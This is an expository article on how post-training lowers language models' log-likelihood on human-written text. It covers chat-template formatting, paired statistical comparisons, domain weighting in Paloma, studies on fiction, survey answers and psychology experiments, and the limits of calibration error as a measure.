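A chat template is a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. Most post-training uses text in this format, so a bare page of a novel is an unusual input for an assistant. Post-training also teaches the model when to end its turn. If the model gives its end-of-turn marker a probability of .30 at a paragraph break and the novel continues, that adds 0.51 bits to its loss, however well it predicts the next paragraph.

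To score with the chat template, a researcher can put a request such as "Continue this story" in the user's turn and the human text in the assistant's turn, and count only the bits needed to encode the human text. Because the request identifies the text as a story, the base model should get the same information in plain words, perhaps as a heading. Giving the base model the template would put it at a disadvantage, because it may never have seen the template's markers.

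Suppose that on fiction the base model scores 0.95 bits per byte with bare text and 0.94 with a heading, while the tuned model scores 1.08 with bare text and 1.01 inside its template. The tuned model's excess is 0.13 when both models get bare text, and 0.07 when the base model gets the heading and the tuned model gets its template. Nearly half of the apparent loss therefore came from the format, and the rest remains even in the setting that post-training prepared the model for. Both results are useful, since some people feed raw text to post-trained models. A researcher who tries several requests should choose among them on separate text, because picking the best one on the test set favours the tuned model.

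Format can also distort results on tests with right and wrong answers. Harmon and colleagues used chat templates for models that had them, and gave base models a few worked examples only to teach the answer format. Even so, some of the forgetting they measured in models tuned on code seems to come from format. When the answer options were numbers, one family of models answered with the number instead of the letter the test required.

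A more basic objection is that an assistant is no longer meant to continue documents, so its log loss on them doesn't measure how well it does its job. This is a fair defence of assistants, since a high loss on fiction doesn't make a model worse at answering questions. But the loss matters when a researcher uses the model to simulate voters, or treats its probabilities as estimates of what people would write, because those uses depend on how well it predicts people, whatever its developers intended.

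Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, give a more specific reason for caution. They cut off sentences from research papers just before a technical term and recorded how highly each model ranked the correct term among all possible tokens. For instance, one sentence about reinforcement learning stops at "Experience", just before "replay". They compared both these ranks and perplexity on papers from the same field with the models' ranks on a reference test written by another language model. Perplexity agreed well with the reference test for six base models but was unreliable for the six chat versions, while the technical-term ranks still agreed.

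This result concerns domain knowledge. Perplexity is a poor way to compare chat models' knowledge of economics because it averages over every token, technical or not, and can rise when a model becomes overconfident, even if the correct term still ranks near the top of its predictions. It is still a valid measure of how well each model predicts economics papers.

Ranks, like top-1 accuracy, are a poor test for narrowing because they don't measure how sharply a model concentrates its probability. Sharma and colleagues also drop the highest and lowest 20% of ranks before averaging, which removes the worst misses. Their study is small, with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and only academic text. Still, the base models generally ranked the correct terms higher than their chat versions did, which sharpening probabilities alone can't cause. The drop was clearest for Llama 2 7B and Mistral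 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B lost less and sometimes improved.

### Paired differences and their uncertainty

Log loss usually varies much more between documents than between two related models on the same document. Suppose that the log losses of encyclopedia articles have a standard deviation of 0.25 bits per byte, because some subjects are harder to predict than others, and that tuning raises the average by 0.03. A researcher who runs the base model on 400 articles and the tuned model on another 400 gets a 95% interval of about 0.03 ± 0.035, which includes zero. Running both models on the same 400 articles lets the researcher subtract the base model's loss from the tuned model's loss on each article. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.06, the interval shrinks to about 0.03 ± 0.006.

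Tokens within a document are not independent observations. If a tuned model assigns low probability to an author's style, it will predict poorly throughout the document. Treating the 100,000 tokens of a novel as independent would therefore make the confidence interval far too narrow. A document-level bootstrap avoids this. From a sample of n documents, a program draws n at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It divides the drawn documents' total excess bits by their total bytes, and repeats the whole procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If one person wrote several of the documents, or several posts come from one thread, the program should draw people or threads instead.

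Economists have a similar problem with forecasts made month after month, where one month's error resembles the next. The test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995 takes the differences in loss between two forecasters, d₁ to dₙ, and computes

d̄ / √(V/n),

where d̄ is the mean difference and V is the long-run variance: the ordinary variance of the differences plus twice the sum of their covariances at one step apart, two steps apart and so on. In a large sample, a value beyond ±1.96 is evidence at the 5% level that one forecaster is better. If each difference belongs to a separate, independent document, the covariances are zero and the test becomes an ordinary paired comparison of means. The bootstrap then does much the same job, and it also handles documents of unequal length and gives the result in bits per byte.

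With many genres, some intervals will exclude zero by chance. If tuning changed nothing in 546 domains, about 27 of the 95% intervals would still exclude zero.

### Paloma, and the choice of an average

Paloma's 546 domains come from 16 sources and contain about 124 million tokens of English and code. Magnusson and colleagues used existing labels for the domains, such as the name of a Reddit forum, a programming language, an academic field or a Wikipedia category. They aimed for at least 100,000 tokens per domain, after finding on web text that the variance of perplexity falls in proportion to sample size. The number of documents also matters for a paired comparison, because 100,000 tokens could come from a thousand forum posts or from a single novel, which would be weak evidence about fiction as a whole.

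To keep test text out of training, Magnusson and colleagues searched the training corpora for paragraphs that also occur in the benchmark and removed every document that contained one. They ignored paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens, which can match by coincidence, and didn't filter code because its short lines often repeat. They could remove documents because they trained their own models. There were six, each with a billion parameters and trained on about 150 billion tokens. Someone who compares published models can't remove anything from the training data, so the practical substitute is to test on recent text.

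They report results by domain because a single figure rests on the assumption that improvement in one kind of text carries over to the rest. This assumption didn't hold for the models they trained only on text from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Those models' perplexity in some domains didn't fall consistently as training continued.

Separate results also expose faults in the data. One model had a perplexity of 14 on the academic papers in one collection and 391,171 on an overlapping set in another. Assigning equal probability to each of the tokenizer's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 50,000, so the model's unfamiliarity with the subjects can't alone explain the second figure. Magnusson and colleagues warn that domains can differ because of how the text was processed after it was written.

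An invented example shows what an average can do to a before-and-after comparison. All figures are in bits per byte.

| Genre | Share of bytes | Before tuning | After tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 70% | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| Encyclopedia | 10% | 0.70 | 0.73 | +0.03 |
| Fiction | 10% | 0.95 | 1.08 | +0.13 |
| Forums | 10% | 1.00 | 1.06 | +0.06 |
| Pooled over all bytes | | 0.825 | 0.791 | −0.034 |
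| Equal weight per genre | | 0.863 | 0.898 | +0.035 |

The pooled score improves and the equal-weight score gets worse by almost the same amount. Both calculations are correct. The pooled score is the expected loss on a random byte from this sample, so whether it improves depends on how much chat the sample contains, and that may only reflect which texts were easiest to collect. If the other three genres split the rest equally, tuning appears to help whenever chat makes up more than about 48% of the bytes.

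Equal weights are somewhat arbitrary too, because they depend on where one genre ends and the next begins. Weighting Paloma's domains equally, for example, would give its 100 programming languages almost a fifth of the total weight. It is safest to publish each genre's result separately and to choose any weights for a stated use before seeing the results.

Pooling causes a different problem for skill scores, which measure improvement over a simple reference forecast. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands with different climates on a planet where nobody can forecast the weather. Forecasts drawn at random from each island's own climate have no skill, but several standard measures show some when computed over both islands together, because they credit the forecasts for one island being warmer than the other.

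Genres can have different base rates, so pooling them can make a forecaster who knows only the genre look skilled. Suppose the next sentence contains the word "I" 90% of the time in chat and 10% of the time in an encyclopedia, and a sample has equal amounts of each. A forecaster who predicts those rates has an average squared error of .09. A reference forecast of 50% everywhere has an error of .25, so the forecaster's pooled skill is 1 − .09/.25, or 64%. If the reference is instead each genre's own rate, the forecaster's skill is zero.

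Suppose a base model has an error of .045 and tuning destroys all its predictive ability except what comes from identifying the genre. Its skill within genres drops from 50% to zero, but its pooled skill drops from 82% to 64%, which looks like a moderate decline. Excess log loss avoids this problem because it has no reference forecast, though it still depends on the weights.

### Losses that cancel within a genre

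Even a separate average for each genre can hide losses that are offset by gains. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before post-training and 75 afterwards, it may have gained five answers and lost none, or gained 25 and lost 20. Harmon and colleagues argue that gains don't cancel out such losses, since remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They count questions that go from right to wrong as "forgetting" and separately count those that go from wrong to right as "backward transfer".

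Some of these flips are luck. On a test with k options, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly. If its accuracy is a, the share of answers it gets right by luck is then (1 − a)/(k − 1). The share of questions expected to go from right to wrong by chance is

(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after).

If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options, this is .067 × .30, or 2%. An observed forgetting rate of 10% therefore becomes 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for the same case, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

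Across 12 benchmarks covering close to 100 subject areas, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall. Forgetting was highest in culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially, so in a single overall average the gains would have offset some of the losses. Harmon and colleagues caution that a lost answer may still be in the model but harder to elicit. The models also sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers could change between two runs of the same model, and the correction for guessing doesn't fully account for that.

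Log loss allows a similar analysis without right and wrong answers. In the invented example, the loss on fiction rises by 0.13 bits per byte. Every story could have become slightly harder to predict, or nine tenths of the stories could have stayed the same while the loss on the rest rose by 1.3 bits per byte. In the second case, the tuned model assigns much lower probability to some kind of story. A plot of the change for each document would show which happened.

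Measuring the loss on particular words can also help. Magnusson and colleagues found that a few very common strings account for most of the loss. A model could therefore become much worse at predicting unusual names or dialect words without much change in its average loss.

### What human text stands for

A model's predictions can only be judged against a particular distribution, and "human text" covers many. Published fiction leaves out the stories that editors rejected. A forum archive contains far more text from its busiest members than from people who posted once. Counting by bytes gives long documents more weight than counting each document once. For simulating survey respondents, each person should probably count once, however much they wrote. A developer who wants varied stories might count each story once instead.

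Developers may also have good reasons to move a model away from what people write. Paloma includes posts from 4chan and Gab, two sites with a large share of hate speech, because a model's fit to them indicates its exposure to the settings where such language arises. A higher loss there after safety tuning may be what the developers wanted, but it still reduces the model's coverage, which a researcher studying online hostility would notice. Paloma also has separate sets of tweets in African-American and White-aligned English. If tuning raised the loss on one much more than on the other, the difference would be hard to defend as a safety measure.

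A lower loss doesn't prove quality either. Magnusson and colleagues point out that a better fit to a domain doesn't show that a model has gained the skills that writers in that domain value.

### The Pachocki–Kaplan exchange

The figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 describe base models on a single genre, the companies' own code. OpenAI's chart gives "log-perplexity", which is log loss in nats per token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The corresponding perplexities are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the chart and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by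 about 0.156 a year after that.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's base models have become better at predicting OpenAI's code. Pachocki also wants to use perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, which makes the details of the measurement more important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, worries that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. If the new tokenizer packed 10% more text into each token, a loss of 0.90 per token would be equivalent to 0.82 under the old one, so the model would have improved even if the curve looked flat across the change.

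The heights of the two companies' curves also can't be compared. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that each company uses its own data and units, so only the curves' shapes can be compared.

Some critics object to the choice of genre because recent models train on more code and might improve on it faster than on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models. Ivanov used text newer than every model's training data and adjusted the scores for tokenizer differences. Perplexities on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix correlated strongly, though individual datasets sometimes correlated less strongly with each other.

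Ivanov's models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and the larger ones presumably predict most kinds of text better, so the choice of genre may matter little for ranking base models. It matters more for before-and-after comparisons, because post-training can improve a model's predictions of one genre and worsen its predictions of another, as in the example with chat and fiction.

Kaplan accepts that loss helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to basing limits on it, partly because it doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites one of the examples: GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) puts both losses at about 0.90. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but a capability score of only 137.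 Ivanov found something similar in open-weight models, whose scores on a related index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed base-model perplexity.

Kaplan's argument is about gains in capability, but it applies equally to losses of coverage. If post-training can add 22 points to a capability score while the published loss stays the same, it can also make whole kinds of writing improbable without changing that loss. Both companies could check this with models they already have, by running each post-trained model on the held-out code they used for its base model, and then running both models on fiction, forum posts and news.

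## How much predictive likelihood is lost on different kinds of text and response

Researchers have compared the base and post-trained versions of open models, whose developers publish both. The comparisons cover news and encyclopedia articles, short stories, political opinions, survey answers and key presses in psychology experiments. The post-trained model nearly always predicts people less well than the base model, but the loss varies from almost nothing to so large that the post-trained model does worse than random guessing.

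### Articles, web pages and chat logs

Li and colleagues made an early comparison in 2024, with models that are now old. They scored Llama 2 and OLMo before and after RLHF, using two tuned versions of Llama 2: Meta's own Llama 2 Chat, and Tulu 2, which other researchers made from the same base. The test text came from nine collections:

- Wikipedia, arXiv papers and C4, a large set of web pages, all typical of pretraining data
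- BBC news and arXiv papers that appeared after the models' development
- Humpback, a collection of instructions and responses
- three sets of chat conversations, two from Anthropic and one from the OpenAssistant project

The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models on all four kinds of text. The paper plots the increases without listing their values, so it is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. Forgetting memorised text can't explain the rise on the new BBC and arXiv articles.

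The rise on chat data is more surprising because these collections resemble what developers use to train assistants. But the logs contain both good and bad writing by people and earlier models, not only the kind of reply that preference tuning rewards. Further training on the test collections' training sets did not close the gap.

### Fiction

Sui (2026) studied literary fiction in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*. The stories came from *The New Yorker*, which published them between 2010 and 2019, and from Tell-Me-A-Story, a collection by skilled writers in workshops. Sui gave a model each story up to a certain point. The model scored the writer's next sentence, and also wrote its own sentence of the same length and scored that.

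The paper is mainly about the gap between these two scores. It reports the ratio of the loss on the human sentence to the loss on the model's own, and the difference between the two losses. Together these determine the loss on human text:

loss on human text = difference × ratio / (ratio − 1).

For the base version of OLMo 3 7B, the difference is 1.37 nats per token and the ratio is 2.20, which gives about 2.51 nats. For the instruction-tuned version, the difference is 2.08 and the ratio is 3.30, which gives 2.98. The table shows the same calculation for the other models on the *New Yorker* stories. The results are approximate because the published figures are medians.

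| Model | Base (nats per token) | Tuned | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.38 | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 2.30 | 2.38 | 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.17 | 2.21 | 0.05 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.51 | 2.98 | 0.47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2.32 | 2.58 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.36 | 2.51 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.56 | 2.88 | 0.32 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.21 | 2.22 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.48 | 2.93 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.30 | 2.61 | 0.31 |
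| Gemma 3 27B | 2.22 | 2.59 | 0.36 |

OLMo 3 7B's loss rose by 0.47 nats, which raised its perplexity from about 12 to about 20. In both OLMo families, loss rose less for the larger models. It barely rose for Mistral Small, which suggests that a model can learn to follow instructions without becoming much worse at predicting stories.

Llama 3.1 8B's loss on the writers' sentences rose by about 0.15 nats, but its loss on its own sentences rose as well, so its ratio barely moved, from 2.17 to 2.13. Sui counts the model as a second exception because the ratio changed so little.

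These figures have two weaknesses. First, the stories are older than the models, so some may have been in the training data. That is less likely for Tell-Me-A-Story, which came out in 2025 and shows a similar rise (from 2.26 to 2.78 for OLMo 3 7B). Second, the software returned exact probabilities only for each model's 20 most probable tokens. For any other token a writer used, Sui subtracted 2 nats from the log probability of the twentieth. This usually overstates the probability the model gave to rare words. It may also affect base and tuned models differently, because the twentieth token tends to be less probable when a distribution is sharp.

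Whether fiction loses more likelihood than other prose is less clear. Sui compared amateur stories from Reddit with student essays and Reuters news, using eight tuned models. The ratio of loss on human text to loss on model text was 3.11 for stories, 3.07 for essays and 3.31 for news. Stories did stand out on a measure of how much the preceding text helps a model predict the next sentence. Context helped the models more with their own sentences than with human ones, and the difference was largest for stories, at 2.15 nats per token against about 1.7 for essays and news. This part of the study has no base models, so it can't show how much of the difference post-training caused.

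*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) gives some indirect support. It compared text generated by a base version of GPT-3.5 and its instruction-tuned version across genres. The tuned version's style shifted mainly in fiction, including humor, mystery and romance, while its press and academic writing stayed close to the base model's. This support is indirect because a change in how a model writes need not come with a matching loss in its ability to predict text.

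### Opinions, questions and requests

Many uses of a language model depend on shorter texts that differ from person to person. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 such tasks from over 40 data sources into Spectrum Suite. In each task, a model reads a description and some examples, such as one person's earlier answers, and then assigns a probability to the next answer. The number of examples grows from one until they fill a context of about 1,000 tokens, and the reported loss is the average over all these steps.

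The paper compares the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. It tests each tuned model three times, once with the base model's prompt and twice with chat-style prompts, and reports the best result. Reporting the best result should favor the tuned models if it has any effect.

On free text, the tuned model's loss was worse in 117 of 144 comparisons, tied in 25 and better in 2. The increase depended heavily on the model. For requests people typed to chatbots, Gemma's loss rose from 69.4 to 117 nats per request, while Llama's rose only from 72.0 to 77.6. For individuals' written opinions on political questions, Gemma's loss rose from 164 to 203 nats per opinion and Llama's from 167 to 176.

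Post-training made Gemma, Qwen and Llama worse at predicting other assistants' replies. On chatbot replies from the same source as the requests, Gemma's loss more than doubled, from 125 to 259 nats per reply, while Qwen's rose from 124 to 169 and Llama's from 133 to 149. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result on chat data and suggests that each assistant narrows towards its own way of answering rather than a style shared by all assistants.

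### Answers with fixed options

The results on multiple-choice tasks are more extreme. The tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen had a higher loss in all 50 comparisons. The tuned version of Llama had a higher loss in 11 of 25, about the same loss in 11 and a lower loss in 3. The table shows the five tasks that Sorensen and colleagues reserved for testing, with the base model's result before each arrow and the tuned model's after it.

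| Task | Model | Loss (nats) | Accuracy (%) | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number Game | Gemma | 0.705 → 1.80 | 64.3 → 65.6 | .029 → .163 |
| | Llama | 0.864 → 0.770 | 62.5 → 67.5 | .024 → .017 |
| World Values Survey | Gemma | 1.50 → 4.10 | 42.1 → 40.4 | .015 → .223 |
| | Llama | 1.57 → 1.76 | 41.6 → 39.4 | .012 → .024 |
| Political opinions | Gemma | 2.50 → 10.5 | 24.4 → 22.4 | .069 → .239 |
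| | Llama | 2.58 → 2.74 | 20.2 → 19.0 | .084 → .055 |
| Chatbot preferences | Gemma | 1.62 → 4.94 | 38.0 → 44.6 | .041 → .194 |
| | Llama | 1.76 → 1.77 | 36.0 → 39.5 | .075 → .049 |
| Flight choice | Gemma | 1.32 → 4.06 | 41.2 → 40.6 | .040 → .271 |
| | Llama | 1.45 → 1.41 | 42.0 → 40.2 | .070 → .038 |

In the Number Game, people see a few numbers and judge whether another number fits the same rule. Assigning each of the two possible answers a probability of one half gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The base version of Gemma has a slightly higher loss than that, even though its top prediction matches the person's answer 64% of the time. The tuned version's top prediction matches slightly more often, so tuning would appear to help if accuracy were the only measure. But its loss is 1.80 nats, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's actual answers was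 only .17.

A loss of 4.10 nats on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, is what a forecaster would get by guessing evenly among 60 options. The number of options varies by question but is far smaller than 60. The base model's loss of 1.50 nats is equivalent to guessing evenly among four or five options.

The political opinion questions have seven answer options, so assigning each the same probability gives a loss of 1.95 nats. The tuned Gemma's loss was 10.5 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 36,000 for people's answers. Its accuracy fell by only two percentage points.

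The base models also did worse than guessing evenly among the options, probably because they gave some probability to text that was not one of the options. In a related test with no examples in the prompt, Sorensen and colleagues found that base models gave valid answers only about half of their total probability. Losing half of the probability would raise the loss from even guessing by 0.69 nats, from 1.95 to 2.64, which is close to the base models' actual losses of 2.50 to 2.62.

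The related test removes this problem by considering only the valid answers and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. It then measures how far the model's distribution is from the target using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. For most of the seven datasets, the target is a distribution of human responses. After tuning, divergence rose on all seven datasets for Gemma and Qwen, and on six for Llama. Gemma's rose from .147 to .436 on the political opinions and from .094 to .270 on questions from international opinion surveys. The paper's table shows that Llama's fell from .124 to .086 on a task about random draws from an urn, although the text describes the tuned models as worse on every task.

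Expected calibration error (ECE), in the table's last column, is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Sorensen and colleagues calculated it by grouping the probabilities of the answer labels into ten bands and comparing confidence with accuracy in each band. ECE rose in all ten comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. Qwen's went from .020 to .191 on the World Values Survey and from .035 to .228 on the flight task.

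Llama's ECE fell on four of the five tasks. On the political opinions task, it fell from .084 to .055 while log loss rose from 2.58 to 2.74. Tuning therefore made Llama's confidence more accurate on average but its predictions of people's answers worse, and ECE alone would have shown only the improvement.

Across the whole suite, tuning looks less harmful when measured by accuracy than by log loss. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers tune models for.

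### Responses in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues extended the comparison to human behavior in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). Their dataset, Psych-201, has transcripts of hundreds of experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses in total. Each transcript includes the instructions, everything the participant saw, and every response in order. They score the model only on its predictions of the responses.

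In one experiment, participants press one key if a compound such as "airport" is a real English word and another if it is not. One participant rejects "bunkpunk" and "westscheme", accepts "bloodshed", and wrongly rejects "seaplane". To predict people well, a model needs to assign some probability to that mistake, even though the same response would be wrong if the model were answering the question itself.

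Binz and colleagues scored Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 models on held-out participants. In almost every pair, the base model predicted people better than the tuned model. For each experiment, they measured the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two models' average losses divided by the standard deviation of the losses. Averaged over experiments, d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models adapted to process images.

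By the usual convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so all three averages are below the threshold for a small effect. If losses were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random loss from the tuned model exceeded a random loss from the base model 53% of the time. A user who looked at a few responses wouldn't notice the difference.

However, this convention can understate the effect of tuning, because greater variation between responses lowers d even when the two models differ just as much. In the earlier example of encyclopedia articles, d would be only 0.12, yet the paired comparison easily detects the rise.

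Small losses also accumulate when a researcher simulates whole participants, because the dataset has about 125 responses per person. If the standard deviation were one nat, a d of 0.11 would add 0.11 nats of loss per response and about 14 nats per person. The tuned model would then assign a participant's full set of responses a probability roughly a million times lower than the base model does.

The gap between base and post-trained models has grown over successive generations of Qwen. For instruction tuning, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models also became better at predicting people, so the gap may have grown partly because tuning doesn't preserve that improvement. Other developers' training methods may not produce the same trend.

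Tuned models predicted human responses less well than base models in every area of psychology that Binz and colleagues examined. The losses were largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. The psycholinguistic tasks include judging whether sentences are grammatical, giving the first word that comes to mind, and interpreting words such as "some" and "or". The paper suggests that base models have an advantage on these tasks because they are models of human language. For reasoning, it suggests that tuning for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that shape human answers. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them against alternatives. For example, some of these tasks, such as word association, allow far more responses than a choice between two keys, so a tuned model may have more possible responses to mispredict.

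The transcript format does not explain why the tuned models predict worse. The main figures come from scoring plain transcripts, and the tuned models did even worse with their own chat templates, especially in the Qwen3 family. A check of the models' accuracy also indicated that sharper probabilities are not the only cause of the loss.

Telling a model about the participant also barely improved its predictions for that individual. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality and questionnaire results before the transcript, written as an interview. The effect on prediction ranged from d = −0.02 to 0.02 for both base and tuned models. Such descriptions may still bring a model's answers closer to those of a population on average.

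### Which kinds lose most, and the exceptions

The studies use different units, but the fiction study and Spectrum Suite share two models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, which allows a rough comparison across kinds of text. The table shows the percentage change in each model's loss after tuning.

| Text or response | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* stories | +14% | +6% |
| Written political opinions | +24% | +5% |
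| Requests to chatbots | +69% | +8% |
| Chatbots' replies | +107% | +12% |
| Number Game answers | +155% | −11% |
| World Values Survey answers | +173% | +12% |

Post-training reduced Gemma's predictive likelihood least on continuous prose and most on answers with fixed options. One reason may be that grammar and the preceding sentences largely determine many words in a story, so the base and post-trained models both predict those words well. This makes the average loss smaller than the loss on words where writers differ. A survey answer consists almost entirely of the choice that distinguishes one person from another. The order of the rows is tentative because the methods also differ. A model has hundreds of words of context for most sentences in a story, but may have only one or two examples of a person's opinions.

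The difference between the two columns is harder to dismiss. On survey answers from the same respondents to the same questions, tuning reduced Gemma's log-likelihood by 2.6 nats and Llama's by 0.19. How a developer tuned the model seems to matter at least as much as the kind of text.

The clearest exceptions are tests with a correct answer. When Sorensen and colleagues ran the same procedure on eight general-capability datasets, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Accuracy doesn't show whether the probabilities also improved. The other exceptions are individual models on particular kinds of text, such as Mistral Small on fiction and Llama on the Number Game.

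Some additional training also leaves prediction mostly intact. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to draw random numbers from specified distributions. Perplexity on the varied text of the Paloma benchmark stayed largely the same. The paper calls its starting models "base", but most of them were already assistants. The result shows that a short, narrow round of training can do little further harm to prediction, but it doesn't measure how much the original post-training reduced predictive likelihood.

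Most of this evidence concerns English prose and answers to questions. It gives little indication of how much tuning lowers predictive likelihood on poetry, dialect or text in other languages. A model may have less training data for such text, and its writers may depart further from an assistant's usual style.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from models with public weights. To measure the loss in a closed model, a researcher would need the probabilities that both it and its base model assign to text someone else wrote. Sorensen and colleagues note that many companies restrict access to the base versions of their proprietary models, so outsiders mostly cannot make this measurement. Outsiders also lack access to the base versions of some open models, such as the largest recent Qwen models. The best predictor of human responses that Binz and colleagues found was an older model, Qwen2.5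 72B.

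## Calibration error, and how a narrowed model can pass it

On the political opinions task in Spectrum Suite, tuning lowered Llama's calibration error even though it raised its log loss. Both can happen because calibration is only one part of a good forecast. A forecaster with very little information can still be calibrated, meaning that the things it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

### Forms of calibration

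Suppose a model forecasts an outcome Y with a list of probabilities p, one for each possible outcome k. The model is fully calibrated if, for every forecast p that it makes,

P(Y = k | the forecast is p) = p_k for every k.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, calls this property reliability. If a model gives four email sign-offs probabilities of .50, .30, .15 and .05 on many occasions, it is reliable only if people use the sign-offs in those proportions on those occasions.

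Most research on language models tests a weaker property, confidence calibration, which concerns only the answer that the model ranks first. If c is the probability of that answer, the condition is

P(the top answer is right | its probability is c) = c.

A severely narrowed model can meet this condition. In the earlier example, people end emails with "Thanks" 50% of the time, "Best" 30%, "Regards" 15% and "Cheers" 5%. A model that always forecasts .50, .498, .001 and .001 for these has perfect confidence calibration, because its top choice, "Thanks", is right half the time. Yet it gives "Regards" and "Cheers" a combined 0.2%, when people use them in 20% of emails, and its log loss is 0.80 nats above the true distribution's. The earlier model that gave "Thanks" .90 has a lower log loss, even though its confidence is off by .40.

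*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that a fully calibrated model's average forecast equals the overall frequency of each outcome, so such a model can't underpredict "Regards" over the whole test. But *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) notes that full calibration is computationally intractable even to estimate when there are many possible outcomes, as there are in open text.

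A compromise is to pool the probabilities of all the options and compare them with how often each option is right. With four sign-offs, the model above has an error of about .10 on this measure. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, nearly all the pooled probabilities are close to zero, and the same 20% of missing probability, spread over all of them, gives an average error of only about .00001.

Nakkiran and colleagues also define calibration for meanings. They draw 50 answers to a question at a temperature of 1 and group the ones that mean the same thing, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. They use a second language model for the grouping where string matching isn't enough. The largest group's share of the answers is the model's confidence, and the model is calibrated if, for example, groups with a 70% share are right 70% of the time.

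This makes sense for judging whether to trust an answer, but it removes differences in wording before calibration is measured. Suppose a model divides its probability evenly among those three replies, and tuning then moves 99% of it to the full sentence. Its calibration for meanings doesn't change. But if the other two replies split the remaining 1% evenly, the model's loss when a person writes "It's Paris" rises from 1.1 to 5.3 nats.

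### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots a model's accuracy against its confidence. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the common method of dividing the confidence range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins and sorting the model's top answers into them. Each bin becomes one point, plotted by its average confidence and its share of correct answers. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's lie below it. The plain diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may come from only a few questions.

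Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model answers half the questions with a confidence of .62 and gets 72% of them right, and answers the other half with a confidence of .68 and gets 58% right. A bin from .60 to .70 has an average confidence of .65 and an accuracy of .65, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at .65 raises the ECE to .10. Some researchers use bins with equal numbers of answers rather than equal ranges of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues use SmoothECE, which averages over neighbouring confidence levels instead of using fixed bins. ECE figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

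Chance also inflates ECE, because the formula takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so random gaps in different bins can't cancel. If a model has a 50% chance of being right on each of the 100 questions in a bin, and its stated confidence is exactly .50, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy will still average about .04.

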